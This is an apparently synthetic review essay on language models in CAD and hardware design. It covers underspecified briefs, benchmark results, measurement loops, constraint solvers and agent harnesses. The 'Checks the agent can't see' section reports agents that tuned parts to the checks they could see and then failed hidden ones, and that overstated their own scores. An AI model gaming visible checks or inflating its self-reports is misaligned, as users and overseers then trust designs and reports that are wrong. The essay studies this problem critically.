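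Zhang and colleagues explain that a picture shows the geometry but doesn't give the numbers, which is only partly right because the models also had the original program, with the part's other dimensions. If the program gives the cylinder's height as 20 and the picture shows a diameter 0.585 times the height, the radius must be 5.85. A person with a ruler could get close to that, and even a rough estimate would earn a good part of the score. The near-zero results therefore also reflect the weakness at measuring from pictures that other benchmarks found.

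Adding pictures of the original part to the written instruction changed the overall scores of three of the four models by at most two points. The fourth, o3, gained about seven points, perhaps because the pictures showed what phrases like "the longer end" referred to. GPT-5.3 in reasoning mode lost 20 points on the hardest kind of edit.

The written instructions were also unusually clear, which helped produce the high scores. A second author reviewed each one for ambiguity, and the team revised or removed those that strong models kept interpreting differently. Typical user requests don't go through this process.

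### Mistakes that nobody notices

Gaps in the brief hardly affected whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs ran. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, 12.9% of its programs produced no valid part from complete descriptions, compared with 14.6% on the set with faulty ones. The error in the shape, however, grew almost fivefold. A user who only checks that a part appears on the screen would see little difference.

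Contradictions can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose a brief asks for a 100 mm plate with two holes 70 mm apart, each 20 mm from an end. Those distances add up to 110 mm, so at least one of the brief's dimensions must be wrong. Whichever one the model ignores, the program will run and the plate will look reasonable.

In *I asked Claude to help me design a logo*, for example, Pathak (2026) describes using Claude to design the sign for a dental practice in India. Pathak supplied the lettering, a sketch of a tooth-shaped logo and a detailed prompt. Claude's mockup matched the size of the board, and Pathak and the dentist liked it. After Pathak sent it off, it turned out that the letters had to be bigger and thicker. The designer who later opened the file also found jagged edges on the logo, which were invisible on a small icon but unacceptable at four feet high.

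The brief apparently gave the size of the board but not the minimum thickness of the letters, and Claude met the requirement it was given. Claude also suggested dimensions for different ways of making the sign, but Pathak reports that they were far off. Missing information doesn't explain every failure, though. Even after Pathak asked for thicker letters, Claude couldn't produce them without rounding their sharp corners, and two days of prompting didn't smooth the curve of the tooth. The designer learned from the sign technician what had to change and fixed the design.

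Machining plans have many requirements that experts rarely write down. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025), Karvonen asked several models for a detailed plan to make a simple brass part on a lathe and a milling machine. Most misread the part. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised most of the part's features in about one attempt in four, but its plans still had serious practical mistakes.

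The part was more than ten times as long as it was wide, and machinists take special care when this ratio exceeds three, because a slender part bends or vibrates under the cutting tool. The prompt gave the dimensions but didn't mention this problem, and Gemini's plan didn't address it. When Karvonen asked about vibration, Gemini suggested the textbook solution of supporting the far end, but pressure from the support could bow such a thin piece of brass. Karvonen would start with a much thicker bar, about 19 mm for a 5 mm part, and cut to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut bar supports the part. Gemini's plans also often clamped the part at the end where a hole had to be drilled, so the clamp would block the drill.

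*Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* describes a later test in which Andy, a mechanical engineer, had models including Claude Opus 4.6 plan how to machine two parts on a lathe. He checked each plan against 30 to 50 conditions. One of the available bars was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm for holding it and cutting it off. Every model noticed this every time without being told. But most models usually forgot to turn an extra 2 mm of length so that the part could be cut off cleanly, and none produced a complete working plan for the harder part.

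These cases suggest that the second step of the argument is too strong. Some models recognise some requirements without being told, and a technician or machinist can spot a breach without a written rule. Software can also check any design for general faults, such as overlapping parts, whether or not the brief mentions them. The step holds for job-specific requirements that nobody involved knows. Beginners are the most likely to omit such requirements and to miss it when a design breaches them.

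### Rules in the prompt

Andy also let the models review their own plans, in one version with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. This didn't improve the scores, so giving a model a rule doesn't ensure that it will follow it.

The clearest example is FloorplanQA, the benchmark on furnished rooms. To create the rooms, Rodionov and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro with rules on room shape, clearance, symmetry and zoning, along with guidelines for each furnishing style. A program then checked the rooms and discarded about a third, for example because a sofa blocked a door or a refrigerator overlapped a table. To end up with 1,800 rooms, the researchers must have generated about 2,700.

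As with the machine assemblies, one bad object is enough to spoil a room, so a model that places each of ten objects correctly 96% of the time would spoil about a third of its rooms. Rodionov and colleagues' experience shows that the rules weren't enough, but not how much they helped, because the team didn't generate rooms without them for comparison.

A rule in a language model's prompt makes coordinates that follow it more likely, but it doesn't rule out coordinates that break it. The LEGO software that blocked colliding attachments made it impossible for the model to write them. BenchCAD's list of typical editing failures includes a case where the model was asked to scale all four legs of a part and scaled only two. The result is still a valid program, so nothing stops the model from returning it.

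### A sound plan and a faulty machine

A model can also state the right requirement itself and then fail to build a machine that meets it. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models design cars, catapults and other machines for the construction game Besiege. The models built them from standard parts such as wheels, hinges and wooden blocks, and the game's physics simulation tested them.

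The models often described a reasonable mechanism and then wrote a program that didn't build it. Parts faced the wrong way, were attached to the wrong part or lacked support. A catapult designed by Gemini 2.5 Pro failed only because the container for the boulder was in the wrong place, and a small manual change made it work. Some plans were also bad. When other models received Gemini's written reasoning, their machines looked more like catapults but often still had construction errors.

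More detailed written plans had mixed effects. With step-by-step building instructions instead of a general outline, the average score of DeepSeek-V3's catapults rose from 0 to 6.1, but Kimi K2 went from six valid machines in eight attempts to none.

The study also compared two ways of describing a machine. In one, the model gives the position and rotation of every part as coordinates. In the other, it names the existing part that each new part attaches to, the face it attaches to and its orientation, and software calculates the position. Five models made eight attempts each in both formats and produced 26 valid machines with explicit attachments and 9 with coordinates.

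Much of this difference comes from the file format, so it is weaker evidence for stating connections explicitly than it appears. Three of the five models never produced a readable file with coordinates, but nine of the ten readable coordinate files contained a valid machine, a higher share than the 26 out of 33 for explicit attachments. The machines' performance is better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's valid catapults averaged 8.5 with attachments and 5.0 with coordinates, and Kimi K2's averaged 7.2 and 0, although Gemini's best single catapult came from coordinates.

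Some models also revised their machines better when given a text summary of which parts were connected, which faces were free and which way the parts pointed. Claude Opus 4's average score rose from 0.2 to 5.4, though it had only two valid machines in each condition. Qwen3-Coder went from no valid machines to five, Gemini improved slightly, and o3 scored zero with and without the summary.

Without such help, models had trouble telling whether a program broke a basic rule. Zhang, Huang and colleagues gave them the block sizes and programs of faulty machines and asked which blocks overlapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 42% of the overlapping pairs, Claude Opus 4 found 4%, and none of the other six models found more than 21%. These models date from 2025. In a revised version of the study, the newer coding agent Codex 5.5 built much better cars but much worse catapults than Gemini 2.5 Pro at the first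 attempt.

*A Solver-Aided Hierarchical Language for LLM-Driven CAD Design* (2025) also tested the effect of letting a model state constraints. GPT-4o wrote two-dimensional drawings in a language that let it specify how parts relate. When the researchers removed that ability, the model only occasionally placed the parts correctly. The drawings were also harder to edit, because changing the size meant adjusting every part separately.

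### Models that infer or ask

A short brief would be much less of a problem if models could infer what it leaves out or ask about it, as human engineers do.

Stronger models do seem to need less help. In *Ever Seen Claude Use Fusion 360?*, Scheffers (2026) reports that Lee Hutchinson, who isn't a mechanical engineer, connected language models to the CAD program Fusion to design a clock case. A Qwen model running on Hutchinson's own hardware almost completed one request but made mistakes on the other, and more powerful Claude models finished the job. Scheffers doesn't say what the mistakes were, so it's unclear whether an unstated requirement caused them.

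The ExpConCAD study by Liu and colleagues is a better test of whether models can infer missing constraints. Their method has the model list the elements and operations the part needs, infer the missing constraints between them, and then write the program. The table shows results for GPT-5 on deliberately vague descriptions. A vision-language model scored how well each part matched its description.

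| Method | No valid part (%) | Match with description | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program directly | 38.5 | 4.09 | 0.28 |
| Reason step by step first | 32.0 | 4.05 | 0.28 |
| Write the program, then check and revise it | 21.0 | 5.16 | 0.33 |
| Work out missing constraints first | 0.5 | 6.14 | 0.36 |
| The same, with notes from earlier failures | 0.5 | 6.60 | 0.37 |

Working out the missing constraints helped, but general step-by-step reasoning barely did. Some of the improvement probably comes from the method also sending programs that crash back to the model for repair. Crashes affect the other columns too, because Liu and colleagues gave parts that failed to render a score near the bottom of the range. Repair probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the method in the third row also revises its programs and does worse.

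The IoU stayed low even with the best method. Liu and colleagues suggest that a vague description fits several valid shapes, so a part can match the description and still differ from the reference. This suggests that a model can infer from the word "hole" that the hole must lie inside the plate, but not which radius the user has in mind.

Resolving gaps or contradictions in a description requires asking questions. ProCAD, a system built by Yuan and colleagues, uses one model to check the description and another to write the program. If something is missing or contradictory, the first model sends all its questions in one message, then rewrites the description using the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in this arrangement than when it wrote the program directly. On the set of 2,469 descriptions, its average Chamfer distance fell from 7.80 to 3.10 and its share of invalid parts from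 14.6% to 4.8%. Two small models that Yuan and colleagues had trained for the task achieved 0.63 and 0.9%. Claude resolved the gaps about as well as the model trained to check descriptions, but it produced more unnecessary questions.

GPT-5-mini played the user in these tests, so Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with people, who wrote the ambiguous descriptions and answered the questions. CAD experts scored Claude's corrected descriptions 0.70 out of 1, down from 0.91 in the matching simulated test, and the trained model's 0.79, down from 0.93. The average Chamfer distance was 9.72 when Claude asked the questions and 1.28 when the trained model did. The paper mentions 100 examples, but its percentages of invalid parts (12.2, 14.6 and 19.5%) don't fit that number. They would fit 41, so the differences are less certain than a sample of 100 would suggest.

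Yuan and colleagues also assume that users can answer any clear question correctly. The annotators in their test with people could do this easily because they had the complete description in front of them. Pathak had no such description, and would have had to ask the sign technician if Claude had asked how thick the letters on the sign needed to be.

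## How far do measurement, solvers and design tools close the gap?

Once somebody has supplied the missing requirements, software can do much of the work of turning them into a shape. In a generate-measure-revise loop, the model writes a CAD program, runs it, measures the result and corrects the program. Alternatively, the model writes the requirements as formulas and a solver finds the positions. In both cases, the result depends on how the model and the software divide the work.

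### Measuring a part before accepting it

A useful measurement of the Raspberry Pi tray has to describe the inside, where the board has to fit. After running the program, a geometry engine can report the tray's bounding box, the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains the part. For the correct tray, the bounding box is 90 × 61 × 25 mm, but these are only the outside dimensions.

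A better test is to build a block with the board's outline, move its four sides outward by the 0.5 mm clearance, place it on the posts and compute the volume it shares with the tray. If the shared volume is zero, the board fits with the required clearance. If the cavity is only 85.5 mm long, a block 20 mm tall cuts 0.5 mm into the wall, and the shared volume is 0.5 × 57 × 20 = 570 mm³. The model receives this number, corrects the length and runs the test again.

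Measuring a part does not catch a mistake that the model also made when calculating the expected value. For example, a model that adds the clearance only once will design a tray 89.5 mm long. If it calculates the expected length the same way, the measurement will match and the model will accept the tray.

Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani (2026), in *CADSmith*, describe a complete loop of this kind. It has five stages:

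1. **Planner.** A language model turns the request into a structured plan that lists the components, the overall dimensions, and the number and diameter of the holes.
2. **Coder.** A language model writes a CadQuery program from the plan. Software gives it the relevant entries from a reference of 155 CadQuery commands, along with worked examples.
3. **Executor.** Ordinary software runs the program and measures the solid's bounding box, volume and centre of mass. It also counts the faces, edges and corners and checks whether the solid is valid.
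4. **Validator.** A second language model, the judge, compares the request with the program, the measurements and a picture of the part from three angles. It then accepts or rejects the part.
5. **Refiner.** A language model revises the program according to the judge's feedback.

If a program crashes, a model gets the error message and up to three attempts to repair the program. If the judge rejects the geometry, the refiner gets up to five attempts. It also receives the history of earlier attempts, so that it doesn't alternate between two faulty versions. From the third revision on, it is instructed to reconsider how it builds the part instead of adjusting the same numbers.

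A Claude Sonnet model writes the programs and a stronger Claude Opus model judges them, because a model tends to approve its own work. The software always rejects an invalid solid, but every other rule depends on a model's judgement.

### What the loop gained

Barkley and colleagues tested the system on 100 requests: 50 for simple shapes such as boxes and cones, 25 for engineering parts such as brackets, and 25 for complex parts. They wrote a reference program by hand for each request. The table compares the full system with a model that writes the program in one go.

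| Measure | One attempt | CADSmith |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that run | 95% | 100% |
| Median F1 | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| Median IoU | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Mean Chamfer distance, in mm² | 28.37 | 0.74 |

F1 here combines the share of points on the generated surface that lie within 1 mm of the reference with the share of points on the reference that lie within 1 mm of the generated part. Small errors can leave it unchanged. If a 100 × 60 × 10 mm plate sits 0.9 mm too high, its F1 is still 1, while its IoU is 9.1/10.9, or 0.83.

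The typical part improved, with the volume error (1 minus the median IoU) falling to about a fifth of its earlier value. The Chamfer distance fell by a factor of 38, but it is an average of squared distances, so a few very bad parts can dominate it. If the average covers the 95 parts that ran, the total is about 2,700, and a single part whose surface lies 50 mm from the reference would contribute 2,500 of that. Most of the drop may therefore come from the loop correcting a handful of parts, which is still useful because gross errors harm users most.

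The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of measuring, because the full system also has a plan, documentation and repair attempts that the single attempt lacks. The requests were also unusually complete, giving every dimension in millimetres, the orientation of the part and the coordinates of features such as bolt holes. The judge could therefore compare the measurements with numbers that the short briefs people normally write wouldn't include.

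### What the measurements miss

The plate whose bolt hole was 8 mm out of place would pass almost all of CADSmith's measurements. It has the same bounding box, volume and number of faces as the correct plate. Only the centre of mass differs. The hole removes 283 mm³ from a plate of about 59,700 mm³, so moving it by 8 mm shifts the centre of mass by 283 × 8 / 59,700, or 0.04 mm. The request doesn't state a centre of mass, so the judge would have nothing to compare it with. The judge could still find the error by comparing the coordinates in the program with those in the request, but that check doesn't use the measurements.

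A missing hole is much easier to catch because the part has six faces instead of seven. A plate modelled in inches instead of millimetres is also much easier to catch because its bounding box is 25.4 times too long.

Other measurements can catch a misplaced hole. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents that report success on faulty CAD parts, has 122 checks across 13 tasks. The checks cover overall dimensions, the number of cylindrical surfaces, and the diameter and position of a ring of bolt holes, each with a tolerance. Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS*, likewise propose judging parts by automated tests, the way programmers check software.

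Each requirement in the requests of *Done Is Not Correct* has at least one check. This makes the grading dependable, but it also means the tasks include no unwritten requirements.

A model could follow one of CADSmith's own requests exactly, pass every check and match the reference perfectly, yet produce a shaft coupling with too little room for standard bolts. The request describes a round flange at each end and a hub 28 mm in diameter between them. Six bolt holes, each 6.5 mm wide, lie on a circle 38 mm in diameter, so their centres are 5 mm from the hub's surface. Holes of this size suit M6 bolts. A standard M6 hexagon head or nut is 10 mm across its flat sides, so it extends 5 mm from the centre of the hole at the flats and further at the corners. A head or nut on the hub side would touch the hub, and nobody could turn it.

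### Filling in a form instead of writing a program

LLMForge, described in *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026), gives the language model much less to write. The model fills in a structured form with the type of part, its main dimensions, and the centre and diameter of each hole, and fixed software then builds the solid. The model's instructions include hole sizes for common screws, such as 5.5 mm for an M5 screw.

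This arrangement prevents the model from misusing CAD commands, because the model never writes them. It also limits LLMForge to plates, boxes, cylinders and L-shaped brackets, so the system can't make the coupling with its two flanges and keyway.

The software scores the first attempt, and the model can then revise the form up to three times. Feedback covers missing entries, missing or wrong features, holes too close to an edge, and several measures taken from pictures of the part. The system keeps the best-scoring version. On 97 requests, four of the seven open models tested, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-3-27B, averaged between 0.885 and 0.890 out of 1, and each of the four produced a solid for 96 requests.

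These scores overstate how well the loop would work for a user. The software compares the form with an answer key and reports missing and wrong features to the model, but a user with a new request has no answer key. CADSmith's judge is more realistic because it gets the request but not the reference part.

The scoring also has flaws. The feature score compares the number of holes and the main dimensions with the answer key but not the holes' positions, so it would not penalize the misplaced bolt hole. One of the picture measures calculates how much of its bounding rectangle the part fills when viewed from above. An upright cylinder appears as a circle, which fills only π/4, or 79%, of the rectangle, so even a perfect cylinder loses points. De Curtò and colleagues found cylinders the hardest type of part, and this rule probably accounts for some of the difficulty.

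The revision instructions can even damage a correct design. They tell the model to add rounded edges if there are none, with a radius of 5 to 10% of the shorter main dimension. For a plain 100 × 80 × 5 mm plate, that could mean edges rounded to a radius of 4 to 8 mm, which the customer never asked for.

In a second version, a vision-language model looks at the rendered part and adds comments. The four leading models' average scores were about 0.04 lower in this version. The drop doesn't show that the parts got worse, because the second version calculates the score differently and gives a fifth of the weight to the vision-language model's assessment.

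### Letting a solver find the positions

A loop repairs a complete attempt. With a solver, the model lists the unknowns and the conditions on them, and the solver looks for values that meet every condition, so the model never has to choose the coordinates.

Take the contradictory brief from the previous section, a 100 mm plate with two holes 70 mm apart, each 20 mm from an end. If a and b are the positions of the holes, the conditions are:

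- a = 20
- b = 100 − 20 = 80
- b − a = 70

The first two constraints make the distance 60, so no values satisfy all three. A solver reports the conflict, and the model can then ask the user which number is wrong.

Placing several parts requires conditions with alternatives. Suppose two rectangular parts have their lower left corners at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), with widths w₁ and w₂ and heights h₁ and h₂. They don't overlap if at least one of these conditions holds:

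- x₁ + w₁ ≤ x₂ (part 1 is to the left of part 2)
- x₂ + w₂ ≤ x₁ (part 1 is to the right of part 2)
- y₁ + h₁ ≤ y₂ (part 1 is below part 2)
- y₂ + h₂ ≤ y₁ (part 1 is above part 2)

For the three parts in the 10 × 7 cavity, the model would write this group of conditions once for each of the three pairs, require every part to stay inside the cavity, and allow each part to swap its width and height. The resulting text is short and contains no positions. The solver considers all the parts together, so trying the 6 × 4 part upright in the corner takes a little extra time but doesn't ruin the layout. Requiring a clearance of c between parts only changes the first condition to x₁ + w₁ + c ≤ x₂, and the others in the same way.

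For larger loads, a model can write its own search program, like the packing program in *Evolving in Thought Space*. Such a program usually finds good arrangements faster than a solver that covers every possibility, but failing to find an arrangement doesn't prove that none exists. The same is true of a solver that runs out of time, as the one for the tea table did.

Moving parts make design harder still, because the geometric constraints have to hold in every position. In *Agent-Aided Design for Dynamic CAD Models*, Adler, Russo and Cafarella (2026) gave an agent the open-source CAD program FreeCAD and an assembly solver, and adapted both to give the agent a clear signal when parts don't fit together. They report that the system can then build assemblies with movable parts, and they describe the solver as a remedy for the models' imperfect spatial reasoning.

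### Stating the question before calculating

A solver gives an exact answer to the problem the model writes down, so the weak point becomes how the model states the problem. *Geometrically-Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, from the computer-vision conference CVPR) argues that earlier tool-using systems neglected this step. In those systems, the tools did the final calculation correctly, but the model planned the calculation without constraints and often planned the wrong one.

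In one example, a model is asked where a table is from the viewpoint of somebody sitting on a sofa. The model may call the right tools and still calculate from the camera's viewpoint, which reverses left and right if the sofa faces the camera.

Before it can use any tool, the Geometrically-Constrained Agent has to write down the quantity it must find and the reference frame, meaning the directions in which it will measure. The frame must be tied to an object, a camera or a line between two places. If the question says that the oven is north of the sink, the line from the sink to the oven defines north. For somebody washing their hands, forward is the opposite of the direction the sink faces.

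Only then does the calculation start. In another example, a fireplace faces north and the question is which way a painting in the fitness area faces. The steps are:

1. The model fixes north as the direction in which the fireplace faces, and names the painting's direction as the quantity to find.
2. Software reconstructs the rooms in three dimensions from the pictures and determines which way the fireplace points.
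3. Software detects the painting. It finds two candidates, and the model has to settle this ambiguity.
4. The model writes code that converts the painting's direction into the fireplace's frame. A small library supplies tested formulas, so the model doesn't have to recall them.
5. The code returns "east".

The model contributes its understanding of the question, its choice between candidates and the final program. Other software contributes the measurements.

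The final program can still be wrong. The abridged code printed in the paper tests for north first and returns it whenever the painting points even slightly north. Taken literally, it would return "north" for a painting that points only ten degrees north of due east. The correct test would compare how far the painting points in each direction.

Chen, Lu and colleagues report that the method improved the performance of several vision-language models by about 37% on average and beat existing trained and tool-using systems by about 27%. Both figures come from questions about pictures. An answer such as "east" is often still correct when the reconstruction is off by 20 degrees, but a hole drilled 20 degrees off is useless, so we can't assume the same gain in design.

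Requiring a model to define its reference frame before it writes any geometry would help with design briefs, though. In the Text2CAD-Bench example, the model's output would then show which point it took as the "face origin", and a user could correct that choice.

### What a score with tools measures

Version 2.1 of BenchCAD allows a rough comparison between a change of model and a change of tools. Its main test has 100 cases in six kinds of task, which include rebuilding parts and assemblies from engineering drawings and wiring circuit boards. In November 2026, Stevenson reported these scores, where 1 would be perfect:

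| Model | Standard harness | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.754 | 0.835 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.444 |

Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, lets a model write and run programs, inspect the results and try again. The newer model scored 0.39 higher than its predecessor in Claude Code. Switching from the standard harness to Claude Code raised the newer model's score by only 0.08.

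Stevenson attributes the score of 0.835 partly to the ability to inspect and revise work. But Fable 5.1 ran in the same configuration and scored little more than half as much, so the tools alone can't explain the improvement. The newer model must either reason better about shapes or make better use of what it inspects, though we can't tell which from the scores.

The smaller difference, between the harnesses, is harder to interpret. BenchCAD's developers warn that scores from different harnesses aren't comparable. A harness determines which tools the model has, how long it may work, how much of its earlier work it can consult, and whether it gets a picture, a measurement or only an error message after each attempt. With 100 cases, a difference of 0.08 could also easily arise by chance if each case counted simply as right or wrong. The standard harness includes some tools, so 0.754 isn't an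 unaided score. Version 2.1 also isn't directly comparable with version 2.0.

BenchCAD's developers calculate its leaderboard scores from the models' raw output rather than accepting figures that companies report. This protects against generous scoring, but not against a company choosing the harness that suits its model best.

*CAD-from-Code* (2026) illustrates how easily a benchmark can mix the effects of a model with those of its harness. Six models each had one attempt at 85 tasks, with up to three hours per task. Five of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, ran in the Claude Code harness, while Gemini 4 Argon ran in OpenCode. The test therefore can't show how much of any difference between Gemini and the other models comes from the harness.

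*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design problems, tested how much the harness matters when the tools are broadly similar. It ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 16 design tasks, first in their own companies' harnesses and then in mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler one. Average scores were about the same, but the simple harness used 63% fewer tokens with Sol and 38% fewer with Sonnet. Results on individual tasks did change, so the choice of harness may still matter for a particular job.

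Autodesk (2026), which makes CAD software, suggests in its problem statement for an engineering hackathon that the tools, feedback loops and visual checks around a model may matter as much as the model itself. Its evidence is that models that persisted longer and wrote more reasoning did noticeably better at editing CAD files. However, persistence depends partly on the model, which may stop even when the software around it prompts it to continue.

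The two findings are compatible. Giving a model a way to run and measure its design can make a large difference, as Python did for GPT-4.1 on distances and placements in FloorplanQA. Switching between well-equipped harnesses after that seems to make much less difference.

### Checks the agent can't see

A model that can run its own checks may learn only to satisfy those checks. *CADAgentBench* (Wu, December 2026) tested this with 200 public tasks based on real industrial parts and published standards. In some tasks, the agent has to rebuild a given part. In others, it has to design and optimise a part that carries a load, and there is no single correct answer.

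In each task, the agent works in a closed environment where it can render the part in three dimensions and run a physics solver. A separate program with fixed rules then grades the part at its true size and applies loads that the agent couldn't test. Wu changed the dimensions of the standard parts so that a model couldn't succeed by recalling the published tables.

The best of 11 agents scored 75.0% overall, and models from different companies led the two kinds of task. On the design tasks, agents often tuned their parts to the checks available while they worked, then failed the final checks.

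A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent has to design a light bar, 100 mm long and fixed at one end, that carries 100 N hanging from the other end. The stress in the bar must stay below 100 N/mm². For a bar of width b and height h, the highest stress is

σ = 6FL / (b × h²)

where F is the force and L the length. A square bar of 8.5 × 8.5 mm reaches 98 N/mm² and passes. Height counts twice in the formula, so a bar 2 mm wide and 18 mm high also passes, with 93 N/mm², and uses only half the material. An agent that minimises weight and tests only this load will prefer the thin bar. But if the final check pushes the bar sideways with just 20 N, width and height change places in the formula. The stress in the thin bar rises to 167 N/mm², and it fails. The square bar barely notices, at 20 N/mm².

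An experienced engineer would expect an occasional sideways push on a bracket and would avoid such a thin bar without being told. The sideways load is an unstated requirement, like those in the previous section. A powerful solver makes the problem worse because it finds the thinnest design that the stated requirements allow.

More checking doesn't close the gap. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks that isn't specific to CAD, gave agents example cases and graded their work on hidden ones. The agents' estimates of their own scores during the work were 25 points higher than their hidden scores. Even when they knew their scores on the example cases, they overestimated the hidden result by 18.5 points.

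The agents in *OWE-Bench* checked their work. Gemini 4 Argon built checks into 14 of its 16 solutions, but it had the largest gap between its scores on the example cases and on the hidden ones. Removing the checks from the solutions of another model, Sol, lowered its scores more on the example cases than on the hidden ones, which suggests that the checks mainly helped with cases the agent already had. Telling agents to validate their work made no difference. *OWE-Bench* concludes that what matters is which situations the checks cover, and that repeating a check on the same cases may only strengthen false confidence.

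Testing the bar under loads from several directions, including some that the brief doesn't mention, would fix this. The idea to do so has to come from the model, the user or a standard that lists the load cases, because neither the loop nor the solver supplies it.

Wu found that dense drawings were the other persistent difficulty in CADAgentBench, even though the agents could render their own parts. An agent can see from a rendering that its part lacks a pocket, but it can't tell that it has read 47 mm as 41 mm, or linked a diameter to the wrong hole, unless it rereads the drawing. Measuring the part wouldn't expose the misread dimension, because the part would measure 41 mm, as the agent intended.

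Results on *PhysDesignBench* are also uneven. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system tested, scored at least 0.5 on nine of the 16 design tasks but at least 0.75 on only three.

### Devices that work

In November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of their models designing real hardware. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. According to Stevenson, Claude Fable 5.2 selected the components, routed the circuit boards, modelled 3D-printable cases and wrote the firmware. It also had to keep track of clearances, antenna positions and the fit between each board and its case.

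Anthropic reports that the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. A little over a year earlier, it says, its models couldn't reliably lay out a circuit board and had trouble designing components that fit together. These reports and the jump from 0.444 to 0.835 on BenchCAD suggest rapid progress on spatial reasoning and geometric constraints in design.

This evidence is limited because Anthropic is reporting on its own model and three successful devices don't give a failure rate. The statement about fixes also concerns the circuits, which can work even if the case doesn't close.

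Anthropic worked with Diode Computers, which designs and manufactures circuit boards, to improve Claude's ability to design them. Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* (2025) explains that Diode's tools turn board design into a programming problem, using a specialised language called Zener that Diode maintains. The model can then write code, which it does well, instead of long lists of coordinates. On Diode's blog, Ur Rehman writes that the company builds the right tools and guardrails around a general model, aiming to produce boards that customers can plug into test stands, planes and robots. Diode has a commercial interest in the result, but its account agrees with Anthropic's that the model didn't work alone.

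OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published on 3 November, covers mechanical and electrical engineering, including the design of a device with its Astra model. OpenAI says its models already help its own hardware teams test ideas and revise designs faster. This too is a company's report about its own product, and faster work by engineers who use a model does not show that the model can design a device by itself.

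Circuit boards suit the generate-measure-revise loop better than most mechanical parts. Manufacturers publish the smallest track width and spacing they can produce, and standard software checks every track against those limits and lists each violation with its position. An agent can use that list to revise the board after each attempt. A 3D-printed case usually has no comparable set of rules. Somebody has to write tests for the particular device to check whether the board goes in, the plug reaches its socket and the lid closes, or else print the case and try it.
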